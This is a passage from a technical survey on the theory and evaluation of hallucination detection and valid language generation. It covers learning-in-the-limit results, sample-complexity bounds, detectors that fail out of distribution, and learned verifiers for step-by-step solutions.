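Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when the negative examples are noisy. For the one-hole class, even one wrong label from the expert makes it impossible if the error can fall anywhere. Suppose that *G* is N and that the expert marks every number "true". If one label may be wrong, these labels are consistent both with *K* being N, in which case the model never errs, and with *K* being N without 5, in which case it does. No detector can be right in both cases, however many labels it receives.

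Assuming that experts can supply the labels is also unrealistic. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 sequences of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to label. Prompts increase the number further because experts have to judge each answer together with its question. The answer "1912", for example, is right for some questions and wrong for others. Many sentences, such as "The Danube is very long", also have no agreed label.

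The authors' defence doesn't cover other features of the model, because these make the detector's task harder than it need be. One is that *G* may be infinite. Language models generally give every sequence of words a probability above zero, so *G* would include every statement unless one ignored outputs below some minimum probability. Any such cutoff makes *G* finite for a given prompt, because probabilities add up to 1. For example, at most a billion different outputs can each have a probability of one in a billion or more.

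If *G* is finite, true statements alone are enough in the limit, for any list. At step *t*, the detector checks which of the first *t* possible statements the model can produce. It answers "no hallucination" if the teacher has already presented all of them, and "hallucinates" if not. If everything in *G* is true, the teacher eventually presents all of it. If something in *G* is false, the teacher never presents that statement, so the answer remains "hallucinates". Like the earlier detector, which looked up known errors, this one only looks up known truths. It would be just as useless in practice, since it classifies every truthful model as hallucinating until the teacher has presented all of the model's possible outputs. The impossibility theorem thus depends on models with infinitely many outputs. The important question for a finite model is how many examples of each kind a detector needs,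 and neither theorem covers it.

The order of the examples is another such feature, because the teacher may choose the worst order. Karbasi and colleagues reply that their results carry over to randomly drawn examples. This is true if the detector must work for any probabilities, since a number that hasn't appeared may just be rare, but not if the detector knows how likely each statement is in each possible world.

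Suppose the number *m* has probability 1/2^*m* when no number is missing. After a million examples, the number 9 should have appeared about 2,000 times, so if it hasn't appeared at all, it is almost certainly the missing number. A learner can apply this test to more and more numbers, waiting long enough before it includes each new one, and with probability 1 it makes only finitely many mistakes. Work on how children acquire language relies on similar assumptions. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, 2013) reviews formal results showing that positive examples suffice for a learner that favours the simplest encoding of what it hears.

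The standard of success is strict too, since one false output counts as much as a billion. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. If density means the share of false statements among a model's randomly sampled outputs, an expert can estimate it without a list of possible worlds. By a standard bound, about 18,500 labelled outputs are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to that model and that source of prompts, and it doesn't identify which unlabelled outputs are false.

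## Where labelled errors do not generalise: isolated facts and unfamiliar data

Labels make detection possible in the limit, but a detector can judge an unlabelled statement only if the labelled ones contain information about it. When the facts are unrelated, they contain none. Even when the facts are related, the detector may learn a pattern that holds only in its training data.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

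*Why language models hallucinate*, the OpenAI paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, studies unrelated facts through a task called Is-It-Valid. In this task, a classifier sees strings from a finite set of plausible ones and must label each as valid or an error. Half the strings it sees are valid and come from the same distribution as the language model's training text. The other half are errors, each equally likely. The classifier can learn from labelled examples drawn from the same mixture.

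Any language model can act as such a classifier, because it gives every string a probability. The classifier accepts a string when that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.

The paper proves that, if the training text contains no errors,

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The generation error is the probability that the model produces an error. |*V*| is the number of valid strings, which is often tiny compared with the number of errors. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted strings and the total that the training distribution gives them.

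The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|*E*|. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid strings that have total probability *b* in the training distribution. These rejections add *b*/2 to the classification error. The model gives all the strings the classifier rejects a total probability of at least *b* − δ. The valid strings among them account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has probability 1/|*E*| or less. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

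Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted strings too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should remove most of the discrepancy. The bound then implies that a model whose probabilities don't separate valid strings from errors will also generate errors.

### Birthdays without a pattern

Suppose that birthdays are independent and all 365 dates are equally likely. Labelling the statement "Anna was born on 1 April" as true rules out the other 364 dates for Anna, while labelling "Anna was born on 4 March" as false rules out only one. The positive example therefore gives far more information about Anna's birthday than the negative one, but neither gives any information about anyone else's.

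If Boris is missing from the training data, no classifier can do better than chance on his birthday in the Is-It-Valid task. Suppose a classifier accepts *k* of the 365 dates. It rejects his true birthday with probability (365 − *k*)/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability *k*/365. The two cases are equally common in the test, so the expected error is 50% for any *k*. One negative label about Boris lowers this only to 49.9%.

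The one-hole class has VC dimension 1. For birthdays, the VC dimension equals the number of people, because statements about different people can be true or false in any combination, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of people.

OpenAI estimates how much a model has not seen by using the *singleton rate*, the share of training statements that are about a person whose birthday appears exactly once. The model may well have memorised those birthdays, but the rate is useful because, as Alan Turing found, the share of observations that occur only once estimates the probability that the next one will be new.

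For example, suppose the training text contains 1.6 million statements of people's birthdays, each equally likely to be about any of a million people. About 20% of the statements concern someone who appears only once, and about 20% of the people do not appear at all. A model that always names a date will be wrong about nearly all of the people who do not appear, so its error rate is about 20%.

The theorem applies to any learning algorithm trained on *N* correct statements. With 99% probability, the generation error is at least the singleton rate minus 2/364, minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, minus δ. For the million people, this lower bound is only about 10% when δ is zero, mostly because the term with √*N* is large. With a hundred times as many people and statements, the bound rises to about 18%. The paper also gives an algorithm that memorises the known birthdays and guesses the others, with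 an error close to the singleton rate.

A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about everyone it has not seen. In the example, δ then rises to about 0.2 and the lower bound disappears. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, as the paper stresses, but to avoid it the model must depart from the distribution it is trained to match in pretraining.

This is consistent with what is possible in the limit. After ten million statements, only about 0.005% of the million people would still be missing, and in an endless text everyone eventually appears. The singleton rate measures how much is missing at a particular time, which a guarantee about the limit does not specify.

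### Detectors that learned the dataset

A detector for real language models can use the model's activations as well as the facts. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it writes an answer, and they may differ when it is making something up. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on activations and labelled answers. The simplest is a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations.

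Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested several such detectors on RAGTruth, a set of model answers with human labels. RAGTruth covers answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. For LLaMA-2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

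One of the detectors, ReDeEP, estimates how much a model relies on the documents it was given and how much on its own memory. Its developers tuned its settings on labelled data. ReDeEP scored 0.73 on the whole dataset, but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else scored 0.71 on the whole dataset without reading the answers. This rule is also easy to learn from activations, because a linear probe could recognise the data-to-text prompts perfectly.

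Dubanowska and colleagues then used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to test detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth. In the table, SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes activations as input, and a random forest combines many decision trees.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
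| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The theorems on learning from a bounded number of labelled examples and the generalisation bounds for verifiers both assume that the test items come from the same source as the training items, so these results don't conflict with them.

A detector could fit the human labels in RAGTruth largely by recognising the task, so the labels themselves were not the problem. The linear probe scored 0.80 on the whole dataset and between 0.64 and 0.69 within single tasks. The within-task scores show that it retained some signal, and they are a better indication of what it had learned about hallucinations.

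### When the scoring labels are wrong

A detector that needs no labels for training still needs them for evaluation. Many studies produce these labels automatically with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. They label the answer a hallucination if the overlap is too low.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, kept the detectors and answers the same but replaced the ROUGE labels with judgements from the language model GPT-4o mini. The answers came from two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. To check the labels, three people judged each of 200 Mistral answers, including many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed. People agreed that an answer was wrong in 40% of the cases ROUGE had marked as wrong, and in 74% of those GPT-4o mini had marked as wrong.

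The largest drop was for perplexity, a detector that treats an answer as suspicious if the model assigned its words low probability. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score, and about three quarters of the detector's apparent advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

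Other detectors' scores changed less, and some improved. On Llama's answers to trivia questions, the score for perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789. The old labels had therefore inflated many of the scores and distorted the comparison between detectors.

Length explains part of the distortion. ROUGE labelled answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) as wrong whether or not they were, so a detector that reacted to length appeared accurate. Janiak and colleagues found that the scores of one detector, EigenScore, correlated at 0.89 with the length of Mistral's answers. Length does help to detect errors, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Under the new labels, the average length of several answers to the same question gave an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.69 for EigenScore and 0.73 for the best detector they tested.

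### Detectors with and without labels

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for every detector. Their main experiments used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers by comparing them with references. The researchers split each dataset's answers into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

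The table below shows their AUROC scores, averaged over the four models. Only the first four of the seven detectors learned from labelled answers. MIND, PRISM and ICR Probe are neural networks that use a model's internal signals in different ways. Self-evaluation prompts the model to classify its own answer as right or wrong, and SelfCheckGPT checks several answers to the same question for contradictions.

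| Detector | Trained on labels | Questions | Summaries | Tool use | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| MIND | yes | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PRISM | yes | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| ICR Probe | yes | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Self-evaluation | no | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

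Labels helped most with tool use, where the model has to call the right program with the right inputs. The best trained detector beat the best untrained one by 12 percentage points on tool use and by about 5 points on questions. For code, self-evaluation did slightly better than any trained detector in the table. ICR Probe did worse than perplexity in every column, even though it was trained with labels.

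These comparisons favour the trained detectors, because each learned from the dataset on which it was tested. Someone who wants to check a new kind of answer may have no labelled examples of it. The scores of SAPLMA and MIND therefore indicate what a detector can do with labelled answers of the right kind, but are weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. Untrained detectors need no labels, though SelfCheckGPT has to generate several extra answers to every question.

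### Labels from a model judge

Model judges make it affordable to label new data continually. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, use one to train a detector called InnerExpert. It works on models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called "experts" (unrelated to the experts who supply labels). The detector measures, among other things, which sub-networks the model uses and how much their outputs differ.

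The training data came from 2,318 news questions from 2024 and 2025. The model under test answered each question twice, once with a news extract as evidence and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the evidence and marked any unsupported words.

Fonseca and colleagues tested InnerExpert on news questions from the first half of 2026 and on four other sets of questions. Its best version had an average AUROC of 0.91 for whole answers from Gemma 4 and 0.88 for whole answers from the smaller OLMoE. The same version scored 0.75 and 0.74 at picking out individual wrong tokens. SelfCheckGPT, which used no labels, scored 0.71 and 0.78 for whole answers.

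This looks like the generalisation that the detectors trained on RAGTruth lacked, but InnerExpert may be using a shortcut. The judge marked as hallucinated 85% of Gemma's training answers given without evidence and 13% of those given with it. A rule that flags every answer given without evidence would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on these labels. The test sets also contain equal numbers of answers with and without evidence, so the shortcut could work there too. The reported averages combine both kinds of answer, so they can't show how much of InnerExpert's success depends on the shortcut.

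The labels reflect the judge's assessment of whether the evidence supports an answer, which can differ from whether the answer is true. One question asked who won a director's award at a film festival, and the evidence mentioned only "the 'Barbie' director". Gemma answered "Greta Gerwig", who did direct *Barbie*, but the judge marked the answer as hallucinated.

To check the judge, Fonseca and colleagues had one person label 200 answers, half of which the judge had labelled as hallucinated. The person disagreed with 20 of those 100 labels and found hallucinations in 7 of the 100 answers the judge had passed. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge disagreed with a cruder automatic method, so the overall agreement of 86.5% may not hold for the full training set.

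A detector trained on enough labels may average out a judge's random mistakes. But if the judge regularly rejects true answers that the evidence doesn't state explicitly, the detector can learn to do the same. A test labelled by the same judge will then score this mistake as correct, so detecting it requires labels from another source.

### No pattern, or the wrong one

A detector can score low on new data either because there was nothing to learn or because it learned the wrong thing. One way to tell is to train a detector on labelled items from the new data and test it on other items from the same data. If it does well, the new data contains a usable pattern. SAPLMA's results fit the second explanation. It scored close to chance on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth, but averaged 0.78 on questions in OpenHalDet, where it was trained on each dataset separately. This evidence is indirect because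 the two studies used different models and labels.

Good results after retraining may come from another shortcut, so it also helps to compare the detector with a rule that uses only the suspected shortcut, such as the task, answer length or whether evidence is present. Scoring the detector within groups where that feature doesn't vary is a stronger test. For InnerExpert, this would mean scoring the detector separately on answers with and without evidence.

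Another test is to change the statements in a way that has a known effect on their truth. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated test sentences. Negation makes true sentences false and false ones true, but the detector had not learned this simple rule.

It is harder to show that no pattern exists. For the random birthdays, this follows from the assumption that the dates are independent, but in other cases a detector may fail just because it is too weak. In OpenAI's example, counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" follows a rule, but the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, applied the rule by spelling the word and found the single D.

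A model's errors about isolated facts may be predictable even when the facts themselves follow no pattern. If a model guesses the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in its training data, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. A detector could catch nearly all these errors by recognising that the person is unfamiliar to the model, and labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar people might teach it to do so. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets of this kind, including whether a given person or thing is familiar to the model. The detector would still reject the occasional correct guess, because it would have learned nothing about the birthdays themselves.

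## Generating only valid text with the help of a validity check

Correct examples are much more useful to a generator than to a detector, because a generator can avoid producing doubtful text, while a detector has to judge whatever a model produces.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) changes one rule of Gold's game. The teacher still picks a hidden language *K* from a list and presents a text, which contains only correct strings. The learner must output a string at every step instead of naming *K*. It succeeds if, after some finite time, every string it outputs belongs to *K* and has not yet appeared in the text. It is never told whether an output was right. Every language on the list must be infinite, because the learner could otherwise run out of new strings.

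Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single method succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages, including the one-hole class, on which identification and hallucination detection both fail without negative examples.

### Avoiding what the examples leave open

The safest rule is to output only strings in every language consistent with the examples. Suppose *K* is a sequence of evenly spaced integers, with or without a first member. Once 7 and 10 have appeared, 13, 16 and 19 must also be in *K*. The learner can keep generating valid strings this way forever, although no learner can identify *K* from a text for this list of possible languages.

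The safe rule yields nothing on the one-hole class, because any unseen number might be the hole. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method risks an invalid output instead. A language is *critical* if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. At step *t*, the learner finds the last critical language among the first *t* and outputs its first unseen string.

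Suppose *K* is at position *z*. Any earlier language that lacks a string of *K* is ruled out when that string appears. The remaining earlier languages all contain *K*, so *K* is critical from then on. Any critical language after *K* must be a subset of *K*. Once *t* also reaches *z*, the learner therefore draws from *K* or one of its subsets, though it never finds out which.

For the one-hole class, let the list begin with N, the set of all whole numbers, followed by N without 1, N without 2 and so on. Suppose 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 have appeared after six steps. Of the first six languages, only N and N without 5 contain all these numbers, and both are critical. The learner uses the last one, N without 5, and outputs 8, which is correct whether 5 is the hole or there is no hole. In the long run the learner avoids the smallest unseen number. A teacher who withholds a number can keep an identifier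 from ever settling on a language, but this learner never has to decide whether the withheld number is wrong.

No fixed number of examples guarantees valid output on this class, since the learner's next output could still be the hole. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that some fixed number is enough for valid generation when the list of candidates is finite. But even with two candidates, there may be no fixed number of examples that is enough to identify *K*. If *K* is either all strings or all strings of even length, the teacher can show any number of even-length strings before showing one of odd length.

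### Breadth

The definition of success requires very little variety. If *K* is N, a generator that outputs only multiples of a million succeeds. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their own method may generate from sparser and sparser parts of *K* as it moves down the list. They compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. A model that answers "I don't know" to get around the Is-It-Valid bound also gives up coverage to avoid errors.

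In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) define a generator as having *breadth* at a given stage if it could output every string of *K* that has not yet appeared in the examples. A generator with both validity and breadth can therefore output exactly the unseen strings of *K*.

They prove that no such generator exists for any list that a learner cannot identify from a text, provided a computer can determine whether the generator can produce a given string. This condition holds for any system that writes one token at a time, including language models.

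The reason is that a learner could use the generator in place of an informant. To label a string, the learner could check whether it has appeared in the text or is in the generator's set. After some finite time, all these labels would be right. The learner could then guess the first language on the list that agrees with the current labels on the first *t* strings, and would eventually settle on *K*. But no learner can do this on this list.

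Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, likewise conclude that the conflict between validity and breadth is inherent. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Charikar and Pabbaraju also found a list on which no generator at all achieves both, so the computability condition does not cause the conflict.

Negative examples remove the conflict, because a learner whose teacher labels every string can identify *K* from any countable list of languages and then output any unseen string of *K*. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback after pretraining. However, their theorem requires labels that eventually cover every string, far more than people can supply.

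The loss of breadth can be very small. On the one-hole class, a generator whose set contains every number except the smallest unseen one eventually makes no errors and omits at most one correct number. The strict definition still counts this as a failure when *K* is N. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore define *approximate breadth*, which allows a valid generator to omit finitely many strings. They prove that approximate breadth is no easier to achieve than full breadth if the generator's set must also eventually stop changing. The generator for the one-hole class doesn't meet that condition, because the number it omits keeps changing when *K* is N.

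Their follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), shows that stability matters more generally. Some weaker kinds of breadth are possible on lists that fail Angluin's tell-tale condition, but they require the full condition if the generator must also be stable. Kalavasis and colleagues also report that Kleinberg and Wei have since designed a generator that is valid in the limit and still covers a substantial fraction of *K*.

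### Asking whether an item is invalid

None of these results bounds the number of examples needed. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, study how many examples and questions a generator needs. They also drop the assumption that one of the candidate models is the true one.

Without that assumption, a model can produce nonsense even if it fits the correct data as well as possible. Suppose each candidate model draws points evenly from some rectangle, while the real data fill an irregular shape. A rectangle that covers all the data also covers space outside the shape, where points may be invalid. A smaller rectangle could avoid the invalid points but would miss some of the data.

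The learner in their model receives random correct items and may also query an *invalidity oracle* to check whether an item of its choice is invalid. The oracle can be a person or a program, such as the compiler for formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX. The learner must produce a generator whose outputs are invalid with probability at most ε₂. The generator's coverage of the real data must also be at most ε₁ worse than that of the best candidate that never produces anything invalid.

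Generating only valid text can be very hard, even with a validity check, if the learner has to return one of the candidate generators. In a simple example, the real data consist only of the number 0. Each candidate outputs 0 half the time and some other number *i* the other half, and every *i* is invalid except one. The learner has to find the valid one by checking number after number. If the learner may return any generator, it can return one that always outputs 0.

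The main construction shows that the difficulty can grow exponentially. Each item is a combination of ingredients chosen from *d* possible ones, and the real data are the *d* single ingredients, all equally common. A combination is valid if it has fewer than *d*/6 ingredients or if all its ingredients are in a hidden set of *d*/3 ingredients. Each candidate model allows a certain set of ingredients and outputs all combinations of them equally often.

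The best valid candidate allows exactly the hidden set. A candidate with fewer ingredients covers less of the data. A candidate with at least *d*/3 ingredients, including one from outside the hidden set, produces invalid combinations more than a quarter of the time. So the learner must find the hidden set, but the data contain no information about it.

Most questions are useless too, because combinations of fewer than *d*/6 ingredients are always valid and combinations of more than *d*/3 never are. For the sizes in between, Hanneke and colleagues show that there are *e*^(*d*/216) possible hidden sets, any two of which share fewer than *d*/6 ingredients, so each question can test at most one of them. With 10,000 ingredients, there are about 10^20 sets to test.

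A learner that may return any generator doesn't need to ask anything here, since it can output the single ingredients it has seen. Merely repeating the data would be a poor solution in general, so Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any finite class of candidates:

1. Among the candidates that cannot produce any item known to be invalid, choose the one that best fits the correct examples.
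2. Draw a batch of outputs from it and ask the oracle about each. If all are valid, return this candidate.
3. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list of known errors and start again.
4. If no candidate has passed after a set number of rounds *R*, pick one of the *R* candidates at random. Output an item from it only if some candidate from a later round could also have produced that item. If none could, output a fixed valid item instead.

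The last step uses agreement between candidates as a filter. Suppose an early candidate often produced invalid items that a later one could also produce. The oracle would probably have flagged one of these items in the early batch, and the algorithm would not have chosen the later candidate. Items that pass the filter are therefore rarely invalid.

The filter also removes few correct items. Of the candidates that can produce a given item, only the one from the latest round has no later candidate to confirm it, and the algorithm picks that candidate with probability at most 1/*R*.

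The number of questions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, to 1/ε₁² and to 1/ε₂, so it is polynomial where the restricted learner needs exponentially many. But the algorithm runs fast only if there is a fast way to find the best-fitting candidate that avoids all the known errors.

The questions are also relevant because they are about the learner's own outputs. In Valiant's model, a learner could fail on the one-hole class because it never asked about the hole. Here the generator is allowed a small share of errors, so a hole that it almost never produces hardly matters.

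### A fixed number of questions, or no limit

Charikar and Pabbaraju extended generation in the limit by letting the learner ask at each step whether a string of its choice belongs to *K*. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) prove in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* that a fixed number of such questions does not expand what is possible in the limit.

The reasoning is the same as for a fixed number of checks for short errors. Every string in *K* eventually appears in the text, so a second learner can imitate the first without asking any questions. It answers "no" until the string appears and reruns the imitation at every step. Its answers become correct one after another, and once all of them are correct, the two learners give the same outputs. The argument doesn't depend on the task, so a fixed number of questions doesn't make identification or breadth possible in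 the limit either.

Unlimited questions can help with validity on uncountable collections, although they add nothing on a countable list, where a text is already enough. For example, suppose *K* may be any set of integers that contains either all the negative numbers or all the numbers above some point. The learner can ask about each unseen negative number before outputting it. If the answer is ever "no", it switches to larger and larger positive numbers, which must eventually be valid.

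The teacher can defeat any learner that cannot ask questions. The teacher shows larger and larger numbers until the learner outputs a positive number that has not appeared. It then never shows that number, adds one more negative number, and repeats the process with larger numbers. Every negative number eventually appears, so *K* is one of the permitted sets, but the learner gives infinitely many wrong outputs.

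On a countable list, the benefit of unlimited questions is breadth. A learner that asks about every string in turn gets the same labels an informant would give. Bai and colleagues show that it can then identify *K* and so generate all of it.

### Fewer examples for a few questions

A fixed number of questions can still reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Butoi and Cotterell studied this for finite lists of infinite languages. A learner can get stuck if the languages it has not ruled out have only finitely many strings in common, because the teacher may show all of those strings and leave no safe output. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how large such a finite overlap can be.

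Questions help the learner shorten the list of remaining languages. It picks two of them and asks about a string that belongs to only one, so either answer eliminates at least one language.

Asking questions about validity can exponentially reduce the number of examples a learner needs. For ten languages over two letters, each recognised by a five-state automaton that never returns to a state it has left, Butoi and Cotterell's bound guarantees success after 2^41 examples, or about 2.2 trillion. With five questions, the bound falls to 2^21, or about 2.1 million. These are upper bounds, so the learner may need fewer examples.

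On other lists, questions barely help until the learner has asked enough to identify *K*. Another of their examples has ten symbols and ten languages. In each language, a different symbol may occur any number of times, and the other nine must each occur exactly once. Any two languages share only the 3,628,800 orderings of the ten symbols. A question may eliminate only one language, so two can remain after eight questions. The learner may then see all of those orderings and have no new output that is certain to be valid. A ninth question would identify *K*.

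### Knowing that the output is valid

A learner can succeed in the limit without being able to detect that it has succeeded. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that must eventually certify their output. When a generator does so, it has an infinite set of strings that belong to every language consistent with the examples and query answers so far.

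Even unlimited questions don't always make this possible. On the one-hole class, the learner can ask about 1, 2, 3 and so on. If there is a hole, a "no" eventually reveals it, and the learner can certify all the other numbers. If there is no hole, every answer is "yes" and each number it hasn't asked about remains in doubt, so it can never certify an infinite set. If N is not on the list, a "no" must eventually come, so certification is always possible.

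Mansouri and colleagues show that certification can fail even where identification from a text succeeds. One language in their example consists of the strings *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on. Each of the others replaces a single *a*ⱼ with a marker *m*ⱼ. A learner can identify the language by guessing the one without markers until a marker appears, then switching to the language that contains it. But if no marker ever appears, finitely many examples and answers cannot rule out every replacement, so only finitely many strings are certain to be valid.

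By contrast, whenever a learner with unlimited questions can eventually produce only valid sets of strings, it can also do so stably, by settling on one such set.

A statistical guarantee is much easier to get than a certificate. Hanneke and colleagues note that one can test a finished generator by checking a random sample of its outputs with the oracle. As with a proposed automaton, 300 outputs without an error are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. The test doesn't measure how much of the language the generator covers, so a generator that always repeats one valid string would pass.

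## Learning to check reasoning from a fixed set of examples

A random sample of outputs is enough to estimate how often a finished generator errs. In their 2025 paper on learning verifiers, Balcan and colleagues look for the same kind of statistical guarantee. Their learner must use a fixed set of examples to produce a verifier that checks step-by-step solutions.

For the equation 2*x* + 6 = 10, a correct solution is "2*x* = 4" followed by "*x* = 2". The verifier reads the problem with the first step and answers yes or no, then reads it with the first two steps, and so on. It accepts the solution if every answer is yes, and otherwise reports the first step where it answered no. If someone writes "2*x* = 4", "*x* = 8", "*x* + 1 = 9", a correct verifier reports the second step. Its answer on the third doesn't matter, because that step builds on an error.

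Balcan and colleagues assume that the hypothesis class *H* contains a verifier that judges every step correctly. They don't require it to check that a solution makes progress. A solution that repeatedly adds 0 to both sides of an equation contains no mistakes, so a verifier that looks only for invalid steps will accept it.

The paper defines three goals for the learner. One is accuracy on solutions like those in training. The other two require soundness on every possible solution to most problems, and they differ in which correct solutions the learner sees.

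### Accuracy on solutions like those in training

The learner receives random solutions, some correct and some faulty. An expert marks each one as correct or points out its first faulty step. If the first faulty step is the fifth, the first four are correct, so the label provides four positive examples and one negative.

The learner then returns any candidate verifier that agrees with all the marks. How many marked solutions does the learner need for this verifier to err on at most a fraction ε of new solutions from the same source? Reporting the wrong step counts as an error.

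Take a candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε. It agrees with the expert on one random solution with probability below 1 − ε, and on *m* of them with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such candidates, so the probability that any of them survives all *m* solutions is at most |*H*|*e*^(−ε*m*). This falls to δ once

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

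Suppose there are a million candidate verifiers, which could be different language models, for example, and ε = δ = 0.05. The two logarithms are then about 13.8 and 3.0. Their sum times 20 is just over 336, so 337 marked solutions are enough. For a billion candidates, 475 are enough.

The learner needs more marked solutions if none of the candidates is perfect. It can then only aim to get close to the best one, and it has to estimate error rates instead of eliminating every candidate that makes a mistake. With a million candidates, about 14,000 marked solutions are enough to come within five percentage points of the best candidate's error rate, again with 95% confidence.

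All of this holds only for solutions from the same source. If the verifier rejects a generator's seventh step, the generator may rewrite that step and try again, and the rewritten solution no longer comes from that source. One remedy is to require soundness on every possible solution, as the paper's other two goals do. Another is to have an expert correct the verifier while the verifier and generator work together.

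### Infinitely many candidates

The formula doesn't help if *H* is infinite, because ln |*H*| is then infinite too. In that case, the VC dimension replaces ln |*H*|. It is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination.

Suppose a verifier accepts a numerical estimate if it lies between two limits, and the limits can be any numbers. There are infinitely many such verifiers. Given two different estimates, some verifier accepts both, some accepts neither, and for each estimate some verifier accepts only that one. With three estimates, no verifier can accept the smallest and largest but reject the one in between. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

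The dimension limits how many ways the rules can label a sample. A hundred different estimates could be labelled in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30, but the verifiers with two limits can produce only 5,051 of these labellings. In the earlier argument, verifiers that label the sample in the same way count as one, though the full proof needs an extra step because which verifiers agree depends on the sample.

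In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension *d* is finite, the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8*d*/ε) log₂(13/ε) labelled examples is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any rule in the class that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. For verifiers with two limits (*d* = 2), 2,568 examples are enough for the usual 5% error and 95% confidence, whatever the limits are and however the estimates are distributed.

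A finite class *H* of rules has VC dimension at most log₂ |*H*|, because labelling *d* items in every combination takes 2^*d* different rules. For a million rules, the VC dimension is at most 19.

A verifier gives a separate answer at every step, so longer solutions raise the bound. Balcan and colleagues show that if a solution has at most *T* steps, the part of the bound that depends on the VC dimension grows with log *T*, so going from 10 steps to 1,000 only triples that part.

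### Soundness when the learner sees every correct solution

A verifier that is right about 95% of the time may still accept a particular wrong argument every time it appears. Balcan and colleagues therefore also ask for a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no wrong solution, wherever it came from. The problems must still come from the same source as in training.

In the first version of this goal, the learner receives random problems, each with a complete list of its correct solutions. The lists must be short, and the number of possible steps must be finite. For example, the solutions could come from a program that solves logic problems by always searching in the same order, so it produces exactly one solution to each.

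The learner is given only correct solutions, but it can construct wrong ones from them. Suppose each step in a sliding-tile puzzle is a move in one of four directions, and the list contains a single solution of 20 moves. Three of the four first moves depart from that solution, so each becomes a negative example. The correct first move followed by any of the three wrong second moves gives three more. Repeating this for all 20 moves produces 60 negative examples.

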